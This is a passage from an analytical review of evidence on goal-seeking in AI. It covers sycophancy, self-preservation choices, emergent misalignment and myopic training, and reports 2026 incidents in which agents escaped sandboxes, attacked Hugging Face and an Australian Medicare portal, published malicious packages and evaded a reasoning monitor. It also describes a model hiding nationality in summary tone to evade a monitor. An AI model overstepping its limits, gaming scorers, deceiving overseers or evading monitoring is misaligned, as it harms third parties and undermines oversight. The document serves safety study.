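These experiments can also overstate how much capability a restriction removes. A model that has practised for months with a command line may do badly without one because the restricted setting is unfamiliar. Developers often publish scores with and without tools for the same model, and the difference includes any effect of this lack of practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a test that allows no external tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning has neglected that setting, though it has little early data with which to detect a change. A model whose developers had put the same effort into the restricted setting might have a smaller deficit.

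Training a model for a fixed workflow can also prepare it to be an agent. *Kimi-Dev* trains a model on the separate skills of an Agentless-style workflow, with one role that repairs faults and another that writes tests. This makes further training as an agent more stable and efficient. The skills evidently don't require agency, which is good news for anyone who hopes to get useful skills without it. But a developer could also convert the restricted model into an agent at less expense than starting from scratch.

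Filling in the top row would require two models from the same base, one trained on outcomes and one not, each tested in both scaffolds with equal budgets. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on contextualized data. That experiment could fill one of the missing cells, but only if they start with a base model. A finished commercial model would already have skills from the kind of training their design is meant to avoid.

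## Experiments on goal-seeking in systems not trained to act

Comparing two models from the same base, only one of them trained on outcomes, would also help answer the safety question. If training a system to act is what gives it goals nobody specified, the model without that training should not have them. Researchers have looked for such goals in systems ranging from a forecaster with two parameters to language models that developers saved after each stage of training.

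### A forecaster that made its own task easier

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a forecasting task in which forecasts can affect later outcomes. In each round, a forecaster predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so zero is the best honest prediction for each. But whenever the forecast for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have an expected squared error of 2 per round. A forecaster that always predicts zero for A and slightly more than 0.5 for B reduces this to about 1.25, all of it from B, because its forecasts make A predictable.

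Ordinary training almost never found the loophole. It adjusts the forecaster after each round according to that round's error, and within a single round a forecast of 0.5 for B is simply worse than zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate:

1. Train several forecasters side by side for a set number of rounds.
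2. Score each one on its error in the last round.
3. Overwrite the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
4. Change the learning rates slightly at random, and repeat.

A forecaster whose prediction for B drifts above 0.5 gets an A that is easier to predict, so it scores well and the loop copies it. With large populations, the forecasters often ended up exploiting this loophole, even though the task and the error measure had not changed. A forecaster made of two numbers is too simple to contain a plan, so the outer loop must have supplied the incentive. The bounds on answers and memory held, but the outer loop broke the bound on learning from effects, as a laboratory would if it kept whichever version of its predictor performed best in use.

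This bound can also break without an outer loop. In another test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should never cooperate. Plain gradient training passed, and population-based training often failed. But Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed in three of five runs without any outer loop, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates in rounds when it also receives the bonus for cooperating in the previous one. Its estimate then attributes that bonus to the current move. A developer who checked only that training counts immediate rewards would miss this failure.

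Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. A learner that makes the next round easier then helps whichever learner moves into that copy next, so it gains little advantage in the outer loop's selection. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and selection after every round, up to 20% of moves in the game were still cooperative.

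### A recommender that changed its audience

The same paper applies the idea to people's preferences, using a simulated news service. At each step a user arrives, a small network predicts what kind of article they will click on, and the service puts one of that kind at the top. Seeing the article increases the user's interest in similar ones. Types of user who like what they see return more often, and the others return less often. The network only has to predict clicks, whereas the developers of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender wanted it to change what users did. But clicks are easier to predict when the audience is more uniform.

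Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected among 20 networks every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the networks accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user. Some of this change would have occurred anyway, because the simulation makes every recommendation affect its reader. Even the ordinary network violated the bound on learning from effects, since it learned from clicks on its own recommendations. At the same accuracy, networks from the selected population changed their audience more than ordinary ones did, but only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

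The experiment shows that the way developers choose between versions of a click predictor can lead it to narrow its audience. The simulated users follow a few equations, so the results cannot establish how much a real news service changes its readers.

### Flattery at each stage of training

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), attributes flattery to training on human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with published copies from each stage of training. After pretraining comes supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers to users' requests. Preference training then gives it pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers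 a program can check. One test counts how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Another measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and a third measures flattery in personal advice, such as accepting a dubious premise. These are the averages over the three models:

| Behaviour | Pretrained | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
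|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Nearly all of the rise in flattering advice came during supervised training. That stage uses a fixed dataset, so the bound on learning from effects formally applied. However, more advanced models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the examples. A fixed dataset can therefore pass on the results of another developer's rewards.

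The final stage of training raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, but raised Tülu 3's by only 1.5 percentage points. The Scientist AI's rules might allow rewards for correct math answers, but OLMo 3 agreed with users more often after training with such rewards.

Preference training can still cause flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the starting model already gives. The effect therefore depends on both the raters and the starting model, which may be why it varied so much among the three models.

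The pretrained models agreed with users 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. They could do this without aiming to please anyone. Pretraining rewards only the prediction of likely text, and after a passage in which someone describes their politics, an answer with the same politics is a likely continuation.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the influence of a user's claim from how firmly a model held its answer. They tested 13 saved models from five families on multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly. For a question that the model gets right by itself, define

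lead = ln p(model's answer) − ln p(suggested answer).

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. Suppose a pretrained model considers its answer three times as probable as the alternative, which is a lead of 1.1 (the natural log of 3). A suggestion that shifts the lead by 1.5 changes the answer. If further training makes the answer a hundred times as probable, the lead is 4.6 and the same suggestion fails. Further training multiplied typical leads by about two to twenty. The number of changed answers can therefore fall even if users' claims influence the model just as much.

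All the pretrained models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always did so on the fifth of questions where those answers had the largest lead. But the released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. This tendency to give up answers was already present after supervised training, and preference training reduced it in the Tülu family.

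These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' test, in which pretrained models dropped 67.8% of their correct answers. But Yang and colleagues escalated their objections to arguments and citations, and their models answered in free text, which pretrained models often garble. Yao and colleagues used a short objection with no evidence and allowed only a letter as the answer. Giving in to that objection looks more like an attempt to please, and by their measurements it comes from training after pretraining, which does not have to include rewards.

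### Choices about shutdown and deception

Flattery is a fairly harmless unspecified goal. For self-preservation and deception, the most informative comparison is between models that differ only in their pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The others also contrast an acceptable action with one that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

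| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, main questions | Harmful choice, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the relevant bounds applied: the models had not been trained with rewards, they chose between two fixed answers, and each question stood alone. Their choices still depended strongly on what people had written about AI. A model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the 45% is less alarming than it looks. The differences between rows are more informative, showing that text alone can make a model more or less likely to choose self-preservation on behalf of an imagined assistant.

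The difference remained after supervised and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model first trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The extra stories lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four points. Changing the training text might therefore protect conventional models too, with little loss of ability.

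Reinforcement learning has had mixed effects on signs of goal-seeking. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. In a newer model, the trend reversed partway through training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 tasks to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Another language model judged whether each response included reasoning in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

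Such reasoning appeared on 19 tasks after supervised training and 29 after preference training. It peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems and fell to 9 in the final version. In a larger model with 32 billion weights, it fell from 27 tasks after supervised training to 17 in the final version. A developer who stopped before reinforcement learning would have avoided the peak but released a model that did worse on this test than the final version.

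The count is rough, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average. Alparslan and colleagues also didn't test the pretrained model, so their results cannot show whether supervised training had already raised the count. Supervised training can produce this kind of behaviour when the examples call for it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single exchanges to argue against being replaced. The training carried over to 36 scenarios with conversations of up to eight turns. In one of these, the model clearly pleaded for its survival but did not deceive anyone or refuse an order.

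### Narrow training with broad effects

Supervised training can also change a model's behavior in areas the training examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used 6,000 requests for each subject and tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same requests did not produce the effect.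 The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it does not seem to come from damage to safety training alone.

In this experiment the bound on learning from effects held during the narrow training, because the dataset was fixed and nobody scored the model's behaviour in use. The bound on answers did not hold, because the models wrote free text. A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4o had already gone through outcome-based training, which might have made it more susceptible to the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mention signs of the effect in a model that had only been pretrained. They also compared narrowly trained models with their pretrained versions on 1,414 everyday questions. The harmlessness scores for each question correlated at about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores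 explain only about a tenth of the variation in the narrowly trained model's scores.

The format of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the same internal features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did.

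The format of the training examples seems to be at least part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that human-written answers from a chemistry forum, which were also paired with questions, caused broad misalignment too, and that the most downvoted answers caused more of it than the most upvoted ones. A model trained on such pairs learns how to respond to people, instead of learning what villains do as it would from a story about one. This is encouraging for the Scientist AI, since rewriting an answer as "someone claimed X" means the model is no longer in the role of the person answering.

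The rewriting works on statements, but some training signals have no visible meaning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters discarded every sequence that contained an ominous number, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Recording which model wrote each sequence might let a predictor attribute the hidden pattern to that model, but this would need to be tested.

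### Playing a character or pursuing a goal

None of this establishes that the models had goals. A model may write as a villain because the text so far makes a villain likely, or because its outputs serve some aim. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural deception, which is misleading output that arises from training or statistical regularities, from goal-directed deception, which serves an outcome that benefits from misleading someone. To tell imitation from goal-seeking, an experimenter has to change the situation. Imitation should follow the cues in the text, while a system with a goal should change its outputs as needed to reach the same outcome.

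Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment is consistent with models imitating characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common explanation, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training makes one of them, the assistant, the usual speaker. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so training on it makes the model more likely to simulate such characters. Vetter and colleagues found an internal feature in Gemma 3 that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil". Strengthening it made up to 62% of answers misaligned, without any training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only 200 harmless examples to realign a model trained on insecure code.

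The character is not always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad examples. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful outputs but described themselves as aligned AI systems. The second group may have been deceptive, or training may have changed how they answered requests without changing how they described themselves. The difference matters more for predicting what the model will do next than for a user who follows its harmful advice.

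Direct tests of goal-directedness usually give the model a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards that goal. Suppose a model correctly identifies the cheaper of two suppliers 95% of the time when asked directly, but chooses it only 70% of the time when asked to minimise a project's costs. The model falls short on goal-directedness because it has the skill but doesn't fully use it. On four tasks of this general kind, most leading models in early 2025 were not fully goal-directed.

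*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests how an agent responds when its situation changes. The agent performed well when the experimenters transformed an environment without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant objects that resembled goals could distract it. The same agent can therefore show both what looks like pursuit of a goal and what looks like a response to surface cues.

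A low score on these tests is only weak evidence that a model has no goals beyond the one it was assigned. The model might make little effort towards the assigned goal because it tends towards another one. A high score is not necessarily a cause for concern, since users want agents to follow instructions. The tests would be more relevant to non-agentic systems if experimenters assigned no goal and checked whether the outputs still favoured the same outcome across many situations.

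### Training that looks only one step ahead

Some designs keep reinforcement learning but remove its reward for long-term plans. One is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which reinforces each action only according to that step's reward. The reward can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, but training does not use what actually happens later.

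In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then code that must pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 1.0, and that the later code passes 60% of the thorough tests or 95% of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the test-writing step with the sum of both scores, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 1.95 for trivial ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA rewards that step with the test score alone, which is 1.0 in both cases, so training does not favour trivial tests.

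Ordinary training produced simple tests that were easy to pass, and code that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower training reward but higher scores on the separate tests. A user would care about the quality of the code, so in this case the restriction increased useful performance.

MONA led to a clearer loss of accuracy in a second experiment, in which a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch. Changing a Welsh applicant into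 an English one with the same finances made the summary more negative. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it was about as accurate as possible without that information. A bank subject to discrimination law would want to give up the extra accuracy that came from using nationality.

In the third experiment, a simple program pushes boxes into a hole on a grid. It should push in only one, but if it first blocks a camera with a box, it can collect the reward twice. The program learned this trick when trained with a long horizon but not when trained one step ahead. But when the overseer's judgments were very noisy, the program trained one step ahead could fail to solve the task at all, and it needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well.

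The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for each summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. This fits the population experiments, in which selection by results brought back an incentive that the inner training lacked. MONA only prevents learning from effects beyond the current step, so the model can still flatter the overseer within a single answer.

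Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose more performance on tasks where good plans surprise people. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when the possible harm from strange strategies was still limited. No one knows how much performance a highly capable system would lose, because none of the three tasks had a good strategy that people could not recognise.

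### From small models to capable predictors

Artificial tests like these can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it operates in practice. The forecaster with two numbers shows that a system can steer events without containing a goal. Finding no steering in a small model is less informative, because the model may be too weak to show it. In the simulated news service, for example, only networks that were more than 60% accurate exploited the incentive to change their audience.

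Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with up to 72 billion weights and found that users' claims still had a similar influence. But the shutdown scenarios ask models to choose between two written options or explain what they would do. Picking "copy myself" from a list doesn't show that a model could copy itself, or that it would try if it had the tools. A model may also choose the acceptable option in a written test and act differently during a long task.

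A more basic difficulty is that all these language models answer as an assistant, which the Scientist AI would not do. Given one of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a particular assistant chooses each action. An answer of 45% could be an accurate forecast of that assistant's behaviour. To find out whether a predictor like this had goals itself, an experimenter would have to look for errors that favour some outcome.

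An experimenter could do this with the four sets of pretraining text by rewriting each set as claims with their sources, training a predictor on each, and asking all four how likely certain plans are to cause harm. If the rewriting works, the predictor trained with extra stories about well-behaved AI should learn that people write such stories, but its estimates of harm should hardly change. If the estimates fall, the stories have influenced the predictor much as they influenced the ordinary models. The test would first need a working algorithm for the rewriting, which Bengio and colleagues have not yet supplied.

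## What systems in use have done

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems several times, and their developers published long accounts of what happened. Unlike the models in the shutdown scenarios, these agents had real tools. The accounts show what a bound would have had to stop, and whether the assigned tasks required the freedom that the agents misused. The accounts can't be used to measure what a bound achieves, because the agents had either escaped their bounds or never had any.

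### A test with unsolved problems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access or contact with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck took actions nobody had told them to take. They exploited flaws in a shared service for installing software and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Over several days they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

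Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a shortcut to the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

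Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. This comes closer than ordinary cheating to pursuing a goal that nobody specified, although the agents' shared aim was still to beat the scorer. Other agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or inspect the test's code became more common, and training reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent. OpenAI believes these messages grew out of other training in which agents are supposed to cooperate. This is what one would expect if rewarding results produces goals that nobody specified, but OpenAI did not train a second model without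 those rewards for comparison.

The sandbox already limited what the agents could do. It failed because it contained a service connected to the internet, and because the agents' assigned task was finding flaws in software. An engineer can list the tools in a sandbox much more easily than everything a skilled attacker could do with them. Installing the necessary packages beforehand and removing the service would have closed this route.

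Isolating the agents would probably have lost few correct answers. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from this group, which the agents were not solving anyway. But a non-agentic predictor could not have replaced the test, which was meant to measure what agents can do.

OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. In a later test, adding the instructions and scaffold from the public version of ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less common. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging for guardrails around agents, but an attack is easier to recognise after investigating it than when it first happens.

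### A question about medical spending

In June, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website after OpenAI's research team asked it to research public spending on medicine, Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files and created a small test file.

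At his press conference on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

This incident is the clearest example of a task that didn't need an agent. A fixed workflow could have downloaded the published tables, passed them to a model and reported which figures were missing. The answer would have lacked only the non-public data, which the agent had no right to take. Someone would have had to choose the tables, but a model could have suggested a list for them to approve.

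Limiting the agent to reading websites would not have been enough, because even a request for a statistical table sends a message to a server, and this agent exploited the public interface for making such requests. A safer scaffold would let the model choose from a list of fixed documents instead of composing its own requests.

### Simulations connected to the internet

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. An outside company had built exercises in which an agent had to find secret information on a fictional network. According to its instructions, the agent had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In seven runs, agents entered real systems. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

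Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library, where fifteen real systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran the model from points in the record and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

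Anthropic concludes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not have reduced capability in any exercise with a solution, because Anthropic had intended the exercises to run offline. At least one exercise had no solution within its scope, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. Letting an agent give up is a precaution that sacrifices little capability here, as it would have at OpenAI.

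The assessment also reports a monitoring failure that matters for guardrails on agents. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. It caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The Scientist AI's guardrail is supposed to treat such text as a claim by the agent, not as a fact, and this incident would be a good test of that distinction.

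The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise in July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

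AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It could have allowed downloads from approved sites and blocked posts and messages, and it is now building finer controls of this kind. The exercise would still have been solvable, though less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But this doesn't explain all of the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits when they had the instructions they needed.

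| Incident | Assigned task | Bound that would probably have prevented it | Could the agent still have done the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Attack test software | No shared online service in the sandbox | Yes, except problems it could not solve anyway |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | A fixed list of published documents | Yes, using public figures |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Find a secret on a fictional network | The intended isolation | Yes, if the exercise had a solution |
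| AISI's test | Solve a cybersecurity exercise | Downloads from approved sites only | Yes, but less realistically |

Every bound in the table restricts the system around the model, while the model itself remains an agent. The incidents are therefore better evidence for reducing the actions available to a model than for building models without goals. The Hugging Face case is the best argument for doing both, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a hole in its sandbox.

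Bengio argues that such behaviour could become more severe as AI improves unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. Anthropic's findings support this only in part. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so their lower rate may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also found that the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence did not increase during reinforcement learning, and that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it.

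### Harm through conversation

A chatbot without tools cannot break into a server, but people act on what it tells them. On Christmas Day 2021, a man with a crossbow entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. At his sentencing in 2023, the court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied approvingly. The case shows that a chatbot can confirm a dangerous belief. It does not show that the chatbot caused the attack, because the man was seriously mentally ill.

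Many later cases are still allegations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes an allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded the suicide of a web developer in Montreal. It also lists a 2025 WIRED article about OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these users ChatGPT makes worse. To find that out, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who don't use it.

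The chatbots in these cases only produced text, so no bound on actions failed. Like most chat systems, they had no bounds on answers or memory, so a belief could build up over weeks of conversation. Training on users' reactions can also reinforce a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

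Consequence-invariant training would rule out that reward but not remove all flattery, since Yang and colleagues found that supervised training on fixed examples can also produce it. It would also hurt business, because the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. A predictor that only returns probabilities is more restrictive. It could show a deluded user that a belief is very unlikely to be true, but it could not offer the companionship that draws many people to chatbots.

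People can also misuse AI systems that are not agents. Criminals allegedly used a text generator called FraudGPT in a scheme that imitated ChatGPT's subscription service to steal passwords, according to one entry in the AI Incident Database. In such a scheme, the software writes the messages and people send them. A predictor that only outputs probabilities would be much less useful for writing them, but its answers could still help someone choose between poisons, which is why the Scientist AI includes a guardrail.

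People can also rely too heavily on a correctly bounded system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a single suggested category that supposedly came from an AI, and left every decision to the radiologists. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%.

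### Predictors in hospitals and laboratories

Radiologists can do better with a predictor than without one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups for breast screening. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, software gave each X-ray a risk score and marked suspicious areas. A fixed rule then sent most X-rays to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two.

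In the trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. The trial measured how radiologists and software performed together, so its results already include any harm from radiologists trusting the software too much.

The percentages need some care. The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between one screening and the next. The detection rate is therefore

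detected at screening / (detected at screening + diagnosed between screenings).

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Together, these figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises the detection rate without helping the patient.

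The software is non-agentic in most of the ways that matter here, because it answers one question in a set form and does not choose what happens next. However, the trial compares it with no AI, not with an AI that reads X-rays and recalls patients on its own. Such a system might save radiologists more time, and that saving would be the capability lost by keeping them involved.

AlphaFold is a stronger case on capability because it competed against whatever methods its rivals chose. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and laboratories can spend months or years determining a single shape. In a 2020 contest, entrants predicted shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with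 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold learned from a public archive of known structures and from its own predictions for other proteins. Those predictions had not affected the outside world before the network learned from them, so this did not break the bound on learning from effects. AlphaFold does not need to act because its task ends with a prediction. But people had spent decades choosing and running the experiments that filled the archive. In a field without such an archive, someone would have to produce the data before a predictor could learn from it.

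### The mathematics of autumn 2026

A mathematical proof also has no direct effect outside the page, so mathematics might seem to show what a non-agentic system can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

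A single prompt means that nobody guided the model after it started, but the model may still have tried many approaches, run programs, kept notes or divided the work among copies of itself before it produced the manuscript. If it chose those steps to reach a proof, the system was an agent by the definition used here, even though its output was harmless. An agent that works for days on one instruction needs less human involvement than a predictor that answers a hundred questions from a mathematician.

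According to its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trains its research models with reinforcement learning, and it very likely trained the mathematics model this way too. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the model's mathematical ability depends on rewards for correct proofs, which Bengio's rules might permit, and how much depends on training to use tools or win human approval.

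Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, involved more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge therefore chose much of the direction at first, as a person would in a non-agentic design, but Claude seems to have made more of those choices later.

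The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even at ten tokens per line, that is 170 million tokens, far too many for one reply, so a scaffold must have called the model many times and stored its work between calls. Claude's developers also use reinforcement learning. Neither result counts as an achievement of non-agentic AI, although both are good evidence that AI can do important work with very limited affordances.

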